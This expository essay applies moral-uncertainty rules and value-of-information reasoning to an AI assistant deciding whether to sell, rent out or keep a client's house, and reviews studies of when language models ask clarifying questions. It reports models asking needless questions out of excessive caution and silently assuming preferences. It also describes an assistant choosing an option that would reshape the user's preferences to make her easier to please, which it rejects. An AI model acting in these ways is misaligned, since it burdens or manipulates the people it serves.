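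Real politicians would notice the trick, but Newberry and Ord point out that we can stipulate that imaginary ones don't. They don't specify how good each side is at bargaining. B's party is so afraid of a sale that it would trade all 30 of its votes for only four of A's. Selling would then win by 51 votes to 49. To predict the parliament's decision, the assistant would need a theory of how delegates bargain, which again means the Nash solution or one of its rivals.

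Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can find compromises that averaging misses. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates and three options. The first option is worth 10 to one candidate and 0 to the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth 4 to both. Averaging never favours the third option, whatever the credences. But it isn't clear that their own parliament would pick it either. Each party expects 5 from an even lottery between the first two options, so delegates who value gambles by their average result would reject the third. They would accept it only if they disliked risk.

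Another problem is how much to put on the agenda. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on homeless people or on reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

| Jenny's choices | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
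| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over each question separately, Jenny should toss a coin for each under the Nash rule, and both theories get 0 on average. If they bargain over both questions at once, each gives way on the question that matters less to it, and both get 9. Mara's candidates would also do better if the assistant negotiated over the house together with everything else it will decide this year. But nobody can list all those decisions tonight, and any smaller bundle is arbitrary. Averaging gives the same answer for the house whether it is considered alone or with the other decisions, provided the decisions don't affect each other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness.

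That conclusion seems right for an assistant that already has three options and a rough common scale. Bargaining is more useful for finding a fourth option. A's negotiator rejected renting out because it would tie Mara to the house, so the assistant could look for a one-year tenancy and offer the buyer first refusal afterwards. Suppose this arrangement is worth 7 under A, 4 under B and 8 under C. All three negotiators prefer it to the lottery, and its mean of 6.25 is higher than an ordinary tenancy's.

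### A small credence with an enormous stake

Averages also have a serious weakness, which is that an unlikely candidate can sway them if it gives one option a very large value. Suppose the assistant finds an old email in which Mara promised her grandmother never to let strangers live in the house. It adds candidate D, with a credence of 0.01, under which keeping the house is worth 1,000 and the other options are worth 0. It reduces each of the other credences by 1 per cent so that they all still sum to 1.

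- Keep: 0.99 × 2.4 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 12.4
- Rent out: 0.99 × 6.0 = 5.9
- Sell: 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.1

The assistant now keeps the house because of a candidate it is 99 per cent sure is wrong. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that can deal with only one of two rooms. One room contains a collapsed person, and the other has a 50 per cent chance of containing four people. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, which slightly favors the room that may hold four, with a value of −1 for choosing it and −2 for choosing the room with one. It has a credence of 0.01 in a theory of absolute duties, which assigns −10,000 to abandoning the person it can see and −1,000 to leaving the other room. Weighted by credence, the averages are about −101 for the room that may hold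 four and −12 for the room with one, so the robot chooses the room with one because of a theory in which it has only 1 per cent credence.

Szabo and colleagues formally define fanaticism and prove that expected choiceworthiness is fanatical in the strongest sense they define. They propose two replacements, which both still need a common scale. One is to choose the option with the highest median, the value with half the credence above it and half below. They prove that this rule isn't fanatical at all. But with D included, the medians are 10 for selling, 6 for renting out and 0 for keeping, so the assistant would sell. The median ignores how bad the sale is under B, just as it ignores D's 1,000, and for Mara this makes the rule worse than the fanaticism it avoids.

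The other replacement is a trimmed mean, which removes a fixed share of the credence at the top and bottom of each option's values before averaging. If the assistant trims 5 per cent at each end, renting out scores 5.9, keeping 2.3 and selling 0.7, so D no longer decides the result and B keeps most of its influence. The drawback is that the assistant ignores any possibility with a credence below 5 per cent, including real disasters, whereas people buy fire insurance because of much smaller risks.

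MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that the same problem arises from ordinary uncertainty about facts. Even if everyone agrees about morality, a tiny chance of an enormous prize can dominate an expected value. They expect a solution to the general problem to solve this one too. They may be right, but the assistant needs an answer before the buyer's deadline.

MacAskill and colleagues also suggest assigning probabilities to different ways of comparing the theories' scales. Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that D's attachment to the house is worth 1,000 of A's points or only 8, the same as B's. If it keeps A's scale fixed and averages the two, D's attachment is worth 504, and keeping the house wins by 7.4 to 5.9. If it instead keeps D's scale fixed at 1,000, the other candidates' utilities are multiplied by 1 in the first case and 125 in the second, or 63 on average, and renting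 the house out wins by 374 to 160. MacAskill and colleagues' example, about a man deciding whether to tell a lie that would save ten lives, gives a good result because it keeps the absolutist theory's scale fixed. Since the result depends on which scale is fixed, being unsure about the scales helps only if there is also a reason to fix a particular one.

Equal variance limits D's influence to its 1 per cent share, so renting out wins with 0.44 to selling's 0.19. Equal variance also protects the assistant from a candidate that can't rank the options at all. MacAskill and colleagues worry that even a tiny credence in a theory on which nearly everything is incomparable could leave an agent unable to recommend anything. Like Mara's incomplete ranking, such a theory fits many utility functions, and one of these could value selling at a trillion. If the assistant rescales each function first, a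 candidate with a credence of 0.01 can shift the gap between renting out and selling by at most about 0.02, far too little to change the result.

Bargaining also resists fanaticism, but not completely, since a bad enough fallback can make the bargain favor an unlikely candidate over a likely one. Every rule may have some drawback. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that a rule for tiny probabilities must be reckless, be too timid to accept a small extra risk however large the gain, or rank options in a circle (cited in Newberry and Ord; Greaves and Cotton-Barratt).

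A personal assistant can reasonably start by questioning the utility of 1,000, which means that keeping the house would matter a hundred times as much under D as the whole difference between selling and keeping does under A. One old email is poor evidence for that. Keeping has a higher mean than renting out only if its utility under D is more than about 356, so any lower cap on what a single decision about the house can be worth would make renting out the choice again. MacAskill and colleagues warn that caps produce odd results for moral theories, partly because they make the value of a choice depend on what has already happened. A cap on one person's decision about a house is easier to accept, because there is a limit to how much a house can matter to her. The assistant should still record that it applied a cap, in case the promise really was the most important one she ever made.

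### Rules built into AI systems

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built some of these rules into agents that learned by trial and error to increase a reward. The agents acted in tiny grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In one, the agent could let a trolley hit several people, divert it toward two others, or push a large man in front of it. The utilitarian score counted everyone harmed. The score for a theory of duties counted only the harm that the agent caused, and was −4 for pushing the man, −1 for diverting the trolley and 0 for doing nothing.

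One method gave each theory a budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The researchers weighted the votes by credence and trained each theory's voting strategy against the other's. This method never chose to divert the trolley, which was the obvious compromise. Each strategy learned to use all its votes on the action its theory ranked highest, so the theory with slightly more credence completely determined the outcome, however many people were on the track. When a single budget had to cover two trolley problems in a row, the strategies began to save votes for the problem with higher stakes according to their theory.

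The other method used equal variance, and it did choose the compromise when the credences were similar. Ecoffet and Lehman rescaled the theories by dividing by a variance averaged over all the situations the agent might meet, rather than rescaling them separately for each decision. This is an improvement for an assistant because if B cares about the house more than anything else the assistant handles, B should have the most influence tonight and less when the assistant is choosing a broadband contract.

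The developer problem remained, though. Neither theory ever favored triggering a "doomsday" that harmed a large number of people, but adding that option took up more of utilitarianism's influence than of its rival's, and in many cases the agent stopped diverting the trolley and did nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman linked such failures to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no deterministic voting rule can meet several reasonable conditions at once. They presented their methods as different trade-offs and didn't recommend one.

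Later work used language models instead of grid worlds. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained three copies of a language model on examples of utilitarian, duty-based and virtue-based judgments. They divided each model's scores by their standard deviation and added them with equal weights. The combined scores partly agreed with common-sense morality. But the utilitarian examples came from crowdworkers who rated how pleasant a situation was for the person in it, not for everyone affected. No rule for combining scores can correct a component that measures the wrong thing. Mara's assistant has the same weakness if its figure of −20 is a language model's guess.

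In these systems, a theory's credence is the same for every action. Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that credence should depend on the circumstances. A small robot in a burning building can't predict distant consequences reliably, so it should perhaps give less weight to a theory that depends on them. They let this adjustment differ between actions, and prove that a broad class of rules, including expected choiceworthiness, then violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires a rule to rank one action above another if every theory does.

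In one example, a robot can save either a store of scarce insulin or a patient. The first theory scores saving the insulin at 1 and saving the patient at 0, and the second scores them at 4 and 3. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in the first theory and 0.4 in the second. It uses these credences to evaluate saving the insulin, which gets a weighted average of 2.2. But the second theory evaluates saving the patient with a simple rule about saving lives, which the robot can apply reliably. For that action alone, the robot raises its credence in the second theory to 0.87, which gives saving the patient a weighted average of 2.6. The robot therefore saves the patient, even though both theories favor saving the insulin.

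Szabo and Modgil don't think this is a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. At Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men in individual departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to the most selective departments. The comparison explains the reversal but doesn't justify acting on it. If the robot doubts its forecast about the insulin, it can lower its estimate of that action's value and keep one set of credences throughout. An adjustment that applies equally to every action is also safe, because an average with shared credences can't reverse a unanimous preference.

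This matters especially for Mara, because her assistant has a tempting reason to use different credences for different options. Suppose two tenants apply. The first is worth 6 under A, 5 under B and 8 under C, and the second is worth one point less under each. The second is an accountant who would talk to Mara about rental income every month, and the assistant predicts that these talks would shift her chances of becoming A, B or C to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6.

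- First tenant: 0.55 × 6 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.15 × 8 = 6.0
- Second tenant: 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.1

The assistant would choose the tenant who is worse under every candidate, because that tenant would make Mara easier to please. Better data about her wouldn't prevent this, since the assistant's forecast may already be perfectly accurate. For both tenants, the assistant should use the credences it had before it considered how each might change her.

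## When is a clarifying question worth asking?

Suppose Mara's plane has wifi after all. Her assistant could look for a tenant, the option with the highest mean, 6.0, or it could send her a question first. A question takes some of her time and attention, so it should improve the assistant's choice enough to justify the interruption. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the value of information.

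### What an answer is worth

Imagine first an answer that shows for certain which candidate is right. If it is A, the assistant sells, which is worth 10. If it is B, the assistant keeps the house, and if it is C, it finds a tenant, both of which are worth 8. The assistant can't tell in advance which answer it will get, but it can average over them:

0.55 × 10 + 0.30 × 8 + 0.15 × 8 = 9.1

Without the answer it expects 6.0, so the answer is worth 3.1. No question about which candidate is right can be worth more than that. For any question *q*, the value of information is

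VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*y*) × (best mean after answer *y*) − (best mean now)

where the sum runs over the possible answers *y*, and P(*y*) is the probability of each. If the question costs Mara *c*, in the same units as her utilities, the assistant should ask only when VoI(*q*) is greater than *c*. Interrupting her film might cost 0.2, and waking her might cost 1.

If asking a question takes no time or effort, the answer never makes the expected result worse, provided that the assistant interprets it correctly. Whatever Mara replies, the assistant can still follow its original plan, and it changes that plan only if another option now looks better. This is Good's theorem, named after the statistician I. J. Good. It assumes that the question changes only what the assistant knows. But a question about her grandmother's letters may also change what Mara wants, as the research on reflection showed.

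Delay can also make the assumption false. If Mara replies after the buyer's deadline, the assistant can no longer sell. The best it can do with a perfect answer is then to rent out under A and C and keep under B, which averages 6.9. The answer is now worth 0.9 instead of 3.1.

The theorem also depends on how the assistant represents its uncertainty. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem fails for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, at least under the plausible decision theories for such agents. An assistant that stores a set of candidates without assigning them credences therefore loses this guarantee.

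### Why variance is a poor trigger

A clarifying question is worth asking only if an answer could change the assistant's choice. Suppose Mara's cousin wants to rent the house and look after it. Renting out might then be worth 11 under A, 9 under B, and still 8 under C. That makes it the best option under every candidate, so the assistant would choose it whatever Mara answered. The sale is unaffected, and its value still has a standard deviation of 13.3 across the candidates. An assistant that followed the simpler rule of asking whenever the candidates disagree strongly about an option would therefore wake Mara for no reason.

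If the assistant checks only the option it plans to take, it can make the opposite mistake and not ask when it should. In the original table, a perfect answer is worth 3.1 because there is a much better option than renting out under A and a better one under B. The assistant would miss this if it looked only at renting out, which has a standard deviation of just 0.95.

Another approach is to ask the question that removes the most uncertainty about the candidates. This uncertainty can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

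| What a reliable answer would show | Uncertainty removed | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Which of A, B and C is right | 1.41 bits | 3.1 |
| Whether A is right | 0.99 bits | 2.2 |
| Whether B is right | 0.88 bits | 2.5 |
| Whether C is right | 0.61 bits | 0 |

Of the three yes-or-no questions, the one about A removes the most uncertainty, because the assistant's credence in A is closest to one half. The question about B is worth more, because the answer shows whether a sale would be a disaster. The question about C is worthless, because finding a tenant is the assistant's best option whether or not Mara mainly wants a steady income.

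### When the answer may be wrong

Mara can only predict what she would want on reflection. The assistant can ask whether she would regret losing the family home, but people often predict their own feelings badly.

Suppose first she says "yes" exactly when B is right. The assistant keeps the house after a "yes" and sells it after a "no". The expected result is 0.30 × 8 + 0.55 × 10 + 0.15 × 4 = 8.5, so the question is worth 2.5. Now suppose her answer is correct only some of the time, and equally often whichever candidate is right.

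| How often her answer is right | Best choice after "yes" | Best choice after "no" | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Keep | Sell | 2.5 |
| 90% | Keep | Sell | 1.05 |
| 85% | Keep | Sell | 0.3 |
| 80% | Rent out | Rent out | 0 |

If Mara's answer is right 80 per cent of the time, a "yes" raises the credence in B from 0.30 to 0.63. Renting out then averages 5.5 and keeping 5.1. A "no" lowers the credence in B to 0.10, and renting out then averages 6.3 and selling 5.9. The assistant looks for a tenant either way, even though it has learned a good deal about Mara. The question starts to help only when her answer is right more than about 82 per cent of the time, because a "no" then makes selling the best choice.

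As *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) explains, each option is best over some region of possible credences. An answer that leaves the current credences in the same region has no value. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000) discusses an influential 1984 argument by the economists Radner and Stiglitz that the first small amount of information is worth nothing at the margin. If so, useful information must bring increasing returns over some range, but there are exceptions, and the result depends on how we measure the amount of information.

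Two weak questions can therefore be worth asking together when neither is worth asking alone, so an assistant that values one question at a time would never ask the first. Suppose the assistant also asks whether Mara has ever parted with something of her family's and wished she hadn't, and that this answer also points the right way 80 per cent of the time. If the errors in the two answers are independent, the pair is worth 1.1. The best choice is to keep the property after two "yes" answers, to sell it after two "no" answers, and to find a tenant if the answers conflict.

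Overestimating Mara's reliability is worse than not asking her. If she is right 80 per cent of the time but the assistant treats her as infallible, it keeps the house after every "yes" and sells after every "no". Its expected result is then 5.6, lower than the 6.0 it would get by not asking. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem about free evidence to evidence that is itself uncertain, so a doubtful answer does no harm on average if the assistant gives it the right weight, but the assistant has to know roughly what that weight is.

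A clarifying question can also be worth more if its wording lets the person say "I don't know". Mara might be right 80 per cent of the time because she knows the answer in 60 per cent of cases and guesses correctly half the time in the other 40. If she has to say "yes" or "no", the question is worth nothing. If she can say "I don't know", and does so whenever she would have guessed, her remaining answers are all reliable and the question is worth 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5, even though she knows no more about herself than before.

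### How a language model can estimate the value

For a real request, nobody supplies a table of candidates. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a language model estimate the missing quantities during the conversation:

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It calculates the mean utility of each available action and notes the best.
3. For each possible question, it predicts what the user would reply under each hypothesis. The questions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so there are only a few possible replies.
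4. It adds each imagined reply to the conversation, estimates the probabilities again, and finds the best action under the new ones.
5. It averages those results over the replies, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question.
6. If the best question still has a positive value, the assistant asks it and repeats the process with the real reply. Otherwise it acts.

The fourth step departs from the theory, which requires the revised probabilities to average out to the original ones. A language model that estimates them from scratch may change them too much in response to an imagined reply, which makes the question look more valuable than it is.

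One test was a version of 20 Questions in which the assistant had to identify one of 100 animals for 1 point or diagnose one of 15 diseases for 10 points. The results combine ten animal games with one diagnosis, so a perfect score before penalties would be 20. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 points per question, the method scored 14.14. The best alternative that stopped asking at a confidence threshold scored 11.49, even though the researchers tried several thresholds and kept the best.

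With that penalty, however, an assistant that asked 20 questions in every animal game and 10 in every diagnosis scored slightly higher, at 14.40. Choosing questions carefully gains little when the penalty for asking is almost zero. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method scored 9.07, compared with 8.30 for the best fixed number of questions and 7.84 for the best threshold.

Two examples show where the gain came from. In an animal guessing game, the value-of-information method stopped after 8 questions with only 55 per cent confidence and guessed correctly, while the threshold method took 17 questions to reach the same answer. In a diagnosis, the threshold method stopped after 9 questions with 90 per cent confidence and was wrong, while the value-of-information method took 4 more questions and was right. These examples were hand-picked, but they illustrate the principle that, for the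 same level of doubt, more questions are worth asking when a mistake would do more harm.

The method did less well when the penalty for asking a question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, whereas asking nothing would have scored about 0. At 0.10, it scored 0.9 points less than the best threshold. The method would have stopped asking if it had estimated the value of another question correctly, so the model was probably overrating its questions. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

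### Allowing for later corrections

People can also correct an assistant after it acts, which sometimes makes a question unnecessary. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that includes this possibility when calculating the value of asking.

In its version for ambiguous questions, a language model writes five hypotheses about what the user means and scores from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. It scales the scores to add up to 1 and uses them as credences. The model then writes five clarifying questions and simulates a reply to each one under every hypothesis. After each simulated reply, it revises the credences, drafts a response, and rates how well that response would serve each possible user.

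The penalty for asking a question depends on its length. The user sets a limit on how many words she is willing to read and write per message. Messages within the limit carry no penalty, and beyond it the penalty rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit. A perfect response is also worth 1, so a very long question can never produce a net benefit.

If the user can object to a response, the value of acting now includes the value of a second attempt. REVOIR weights the value of that second attempt by the probability of a correction, which it estimates as one minus its highest credence. It asks a question only if doing so is worth more than acting and perhaps being corrected.

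Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on queries such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. With a small Llama model and generous word limits, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its response was final. When users could correct the response, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its responses were about as good. A variant designed to reduce uncertainty instead of improving the response hardly adapted, asking 9.1 questions when its response was final and 8.5 when users could correct it, in addition to receiving 1.7 corrections.

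An AI can sometimes avoid asking a question by giving an answer that covers every reading. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to list the actors from all the versions, and with some reasoning these direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions, though the scoring didn't penalize length. Mara's assistant doesn't have this option, because it can't both sell the house and keep it.

A second test used ADAPT, a benchmark that simulates cooking for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The ranges below cover two groups of simulated users.

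| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28–29% | 0 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask questions | 43–44% | About 10 |
| Always asks | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR | 50–52% | 2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users' preferences | 56–59% | 2 |
| Model told the user's preferences | 66% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied far more preferences than the fine-tuned model and asked about a fifth as many questions. Calculating the value of each question doesn't fully explain this result, because an assistant can't work out what a question is worth if its estimate of the person's preferences is poor. The version that achieved this result kept a separate probability for each preference. Without examples, a version that assigned probabilities to complete sets of preferences satisfied only 33–36 per cent of preferences, about the same as ordinary prompting.

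Both methods look only one question ahead, so they could miss a pair of questions like the two about Mara's regrets. Corrections are also less useful to Mara than to someone asking about a film. If the assistant chooses the tenant and she objects tomorrow, the buyer will be gone and her objection will come too late. If the assistant has already sold, she can't undo the sale.

### Better questions, and the work of answering them

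Training can also teach an assistant which questions are valuable. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed up to 15 details from very detailed descriptions of photographs and turned the rest of each description into a short request for an image. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to question a simulated user who knew the full description. The model's reward was the share of missing details it recovered.

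With one question for each missing detail, training raised recovery from 28 to 78 per cent. Without questions, recovery was about 14 per cent for both the trained and original models, so the gain came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

The researchers then tested the model with 76 people, who looked at a photograph, described it, and answered questions for as long as they liked. People answered an average of 2.81 questions with the trained model and 4.90 with the original, and the trained model's images were closer to the photograph. Each round also took about a minute and a half less.

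The trained model asked fewer questions, but people had more to read and write. Its questions were about 21 words longer, people wrote longer replies, and the average conversation grew from 195 words to 267. An assistant that applies a fixed penalty to each question, as in Dong and colleagues' method, would not account for this added length and could learn to combine five questions into one.

### When do people ask?

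People face the same choice when they get a vague instruction. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they decide whether to ask based on expected regret, which is how much worse their best available action is likely to be than the action they would take with full information. For Mara's assistant, renting out falls short of the best option by 4 under A, by 3 under B and by nothing under C. The expected regret is 0.55 × 4 + 0.30 × 3 = 3.1, which equals the value of a perfect answer.

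In the first experiment, 125 people chose replies in scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The customer was either almost certain to want one kind of drink or equally likely to want cocktails or soft drinks. When there were eight drinks on offer, people were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if they were unsure. When there were only four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they listed all the drinks instead. Listing four drinks takes little effort and is certain to help, so asking adds little.

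The second experiment, with about 120 people, used instructions. In one scenario, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Participants rated how likely they were to ask which one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings were about 20 points higher when there was more than one option, but no higher for three options than for two. Willingness to open a cabinet without asking kept falling as the number of options increased.

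The jump fits the rule of asking when the answer is worth more than the trouble of asking. If the cabinets are equally likely, knowing the right one avoids, on average, half the harm of a mistake with two cabinets and two-thirds with three. Once either amount outweighs the trouble of asking, the rule gives the same advice, which is to ask.

The effect of stakes fits less well. In the high-stakes scenarios, a mistake could mean breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, yet the higher stakes raised the ratings for asking by only about 4 points. People were also keen to ask when the worst outcome was opening the wrong cabinet, which takes no longer than asking. Perhaps asking seems polite, or perhaps it is easy to say you would ask in an imaginary situation. Either way, an assistant that copied these habits would probably interrupt Mara too often about minor things.

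### Questions about what someone would want on reflection

The evidence that these methods work comes from cases like Fred's diamond, where the person has a settled goal and the assistant lacks a fact about it. The friend knows where the pots are, the people in the image study could look at the photograph whenever they liked, and REVOIR's simulated users knew what they wanted. In one test, those users brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "I don't remember exactly", and REVOIR still gave the best responses when its first response was final. But such replies leave the assistant's credences roughly unchanged, so the test doesn't show what happens when someone gives a confident but mistaken answer, which would move those credences the wrong way. Pranav M R and colleagues say that uncertain or evolving preferences need further experiments.

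The calculation can still help us choose what to ask Mara. A good question is one that the candidates would answer differently, with answers that lead to different emails, and that she can answer reliably tonight. The question about regret does well on the first two criteria, but she would struggle to answer it reliably tonight.

It may be better to ask Mara about something she already knows. In the earlier example, she had a 50 per cent chance of being in debt. The best option was selling if she was in debt, with a value of 8.2, and renting out if she wasn't, with a value of 5.95. These average about 7.1, so asking about her debts is worth 1.1. That is more than asking whether she would regret a sale is worth, unless she can predict her regret correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. If the assistant has permission to read her bank statement, it doesn't need to ask.

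Trade-offs are also easier to judge than distant feelings. The assistant could ask whether Mara would turn down an extra $20,000 to keep the house in the family. Like the regret question, this separates B from the other two candidates, but she only has to compare two present options. Her answer still describes what she wants tonight, so the assistant shouldn't treat it as certain evidence of what she would want on reflection.

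Some trade-offs aren't worth asking about, however important they look. The −20 for selling under B is the most alarming number in the table, but the assistant doesn't need to ask how bad the loss would really be. With everything else unchanged, renting out beats selling unless that figure is above about −0.3, which would mean that selling was hardly bad under B. The assistant would act the same way whether the figure was −5 or −50.

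People answer questions about past regrets from memory instead of making a forecast. These questions are most useful alongside another question, as in the pair that was worth 1.1, but only if the two answers don't share a source of error. If Mara is homesick on the plane, she may overstate both how much she regretted giving away her grandfather's watch and how much she would miss the house. Her answer to a question about what she did afterwards, such as whether she tried to get the watch back, depends less on her mood.

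If nothing yet settles whether Mara is an A or a B, her answer may be a decision rather than a report. The assistant can't sensibly call such an answer right 80 per cent of the time, because there was no fact for it to match.

When a person still has something to discover, time to think may help more than another question. Suppose a week with the letters and the accounts would raise the reliability of Mara's answer about regret from 80 to 90 per cent. If the buyer is willing to wait, the value of asking her rises from zero to 1.05, minus any loss from the delay. If the buyer leaves, her improved answer can only help the assistant choose between renting out and keeping, and it is worth 0.36. So it may be best for the assistant to ask the buyer tonight whether the offer can stay open for another week.

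## Do current models know when to ask?

Mara's assistant could calculate what a question was worth before asking it, but most assistants let a language model decide whether to ask. Several teams tested those decisions in 2026, and their results seem at first to conflict. In some tests, models asked questions when they already had enough information to act, while in others they filled gaps with assumptions and rarely said so.

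### Act, ask or change the request

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) bases its benchmark on a rule for when a model should ask. The model considers every set of preferences that fits what people have told it. If one action is acceptable under all of them, it should take that action. If each set has an acceptable action but no single action is acceptable under all of them, it should ask the question that would settle which action to take. If no action can satisfy the request, it should propose the smallest permitted change to the request and an action that the change makes possible.

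In one example, four residents must choose an apartment. They have agreed to judge each apartment by the lowest rank that any resident gives it.

| Resident | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apartment 4 | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 |
| 2 | Apartment 4 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 1 | Apartment 3 |
| 3 | Apartment 1 | Apartment 3 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 4 |
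| 4 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 4 | Apartment 1 | Apartment 3 |

Apartment 1 wins because nobody ranks it last. Suppose the model doesn't know whether resident 1 prefers apartment 3 or apartment 1. Apartment 1 wins either way, so the model should act. But if it doesn't know whether resident 1 prefers apartment 1 or apartment 2, it should ask, because apartment 2 wins if resident 1 ranks apartment 1 last.

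These two tasks form a matched pair. In both, the model lacks one comparison by the same resident, but only one task calls for a question. A model that always asks would get one task in every such pair right. Each group of six tasks contains two more pairs. In one, the residents haven't settled how to combine their rankings. In the other, they set limits on rent and commuting time, which either leave one apartment or rule out all four.

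Li and colleagues gave four models 4,320 tasks of this kind, which involved apartments, meetings, allocating objects and matching two groups of people.

| Model | Right decision | Both right in a pair | All six right in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.3% | 76.4% | 44.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83.5% | 70.4% | 35.1% |

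GPT-6 Astra made 321 errors, 303 of them in tasks where it should simply have acted. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them in such tasks. These errors suggest excessive caution, though some probably occurred because the models found the puzzles difficult. In 131 of GPT-6 Astra's 303 cases, the task involved limits that at least one available option met. A model that fails to find such an option may conclude that there isn't one.

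A separate test supports this explanation. Li and colleagues listed the acceptable actions under each possibility, so the model only had to check whether any action appeared in every list. GPT-5.6 Terra, an earlier OpenAI model, made the right decision in all 480 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 451, and in the other 29 it asked an unnecessary question when the lists shared several actions. Applying the rule therefore seems easier than working out which actions are acceptable.

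For Mara's house, the rule's advice depends on what counts as acceptable. If only a candidate's favourite option is acceptable, her three candidates have no acceptable option in common and the assistant should ask. If any option worth at least 5 is acceptable, renting out is acceptable under all three and the assistant should act. The rule also ignores credences and the burden of asking, so a candidate with a credence of 1 per cent could require the assistant to ask. The rule is a clear test of reasoning, but an assistant should also consider the value of the information.

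### How the answer format changed the decisions

The original instructions listed the four possible decisions but described the rest of the answer loosely. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified all 720 impossible requests, but none of those answers passed the automatic check because they left out the resulting action or put it in the wrong place.

Li and colleagues then compared three versions of the instructions on the same 2,160 tasks: the original, one that specified every field of the answer, and one that also asked for evidence, such as an acceptable action under each possible preference. The figures in brackets in the table show how often the whole answer passed the check.

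| Model | Original instructions | Every field specified | Fields and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% (50.8%) | 94.6% (94.4%) | 97.6% (97.5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% (50.8%) | 95.8% (95.8%) | 97.0% (97.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.7% (32.2%) | 90.6% (87.1%) | 94.2% (91.8%) |

Clearer instructions helped more answers pass the check, but they also improved the decisions themselves. The effect was much larger in another set of tasks, in which Li and colleagues matched the two halves of each pair more closely. For pairs about a missing preference, GPT-6 Astra got both halves right in 44 per cent of cases under the original instructions and 98 per cent when the instructions specified every field. Perhaps having to name the resident and the two options makes a model notice that the answer wouldn't matter, although the experiment doesn't show this.

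Other changes had mixed effects. When the models could pick from four ready-made answers, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro made better decisions, but Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 90.6 to 83.4 per cent. A model's error rate under one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence of how often it will ask unnecessary questions in other settings.

### Models that assume instead of asking

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, found the opposite error. They gave models a person's ranking of individual items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. Suppose someone ranks pizza first, then sushi, burgers and soup. She should prefer pizza and burgers to sushi and soup, because she ranks pizza above sushi and burgers above soup. But her ranking doesn't show whether she prefers pizza and soup to sushi and burgers.

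In undetermined cases like this, the models chose the bundle with the single best item at least 80 per cent of the time, even when the other bundle contained more than 20 items. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption, and giving them credit when they did hardly improved their scores.

Giving models the option to say they lacked information helped them recognize when they couldn't infer a preference, but made them less accurate when they could. In another test, the models saw up to 150 comparisons among 100 items and had to say which of two items the person preferred. With the longest list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recognized that the comparisons left a pair undetermined when it answered freely, but always recognized this when a multiple-choice version offered "not enough information to decide". However, it chose that option too often, and its accuracy on pairs that did have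 an answer fell from 100 to 33 per cent.

This suggests that differences in prompt wording explain much of the conflict between the two studies. Li and colleagues' prompts pointed out what was missing and listed asking as an option. Hosseini and colleagues' free-form prompts did neither, so the models had to notice what was missing and raise it themselves.

The tasks also differ. A question about an undetermined preference has no answer, but it may still be possible to decide what to do. In Hosseini and colleagues' study, the model had to identify missing information, while in Li and colleagues' study it often had to identify that the missing information didn't matter.

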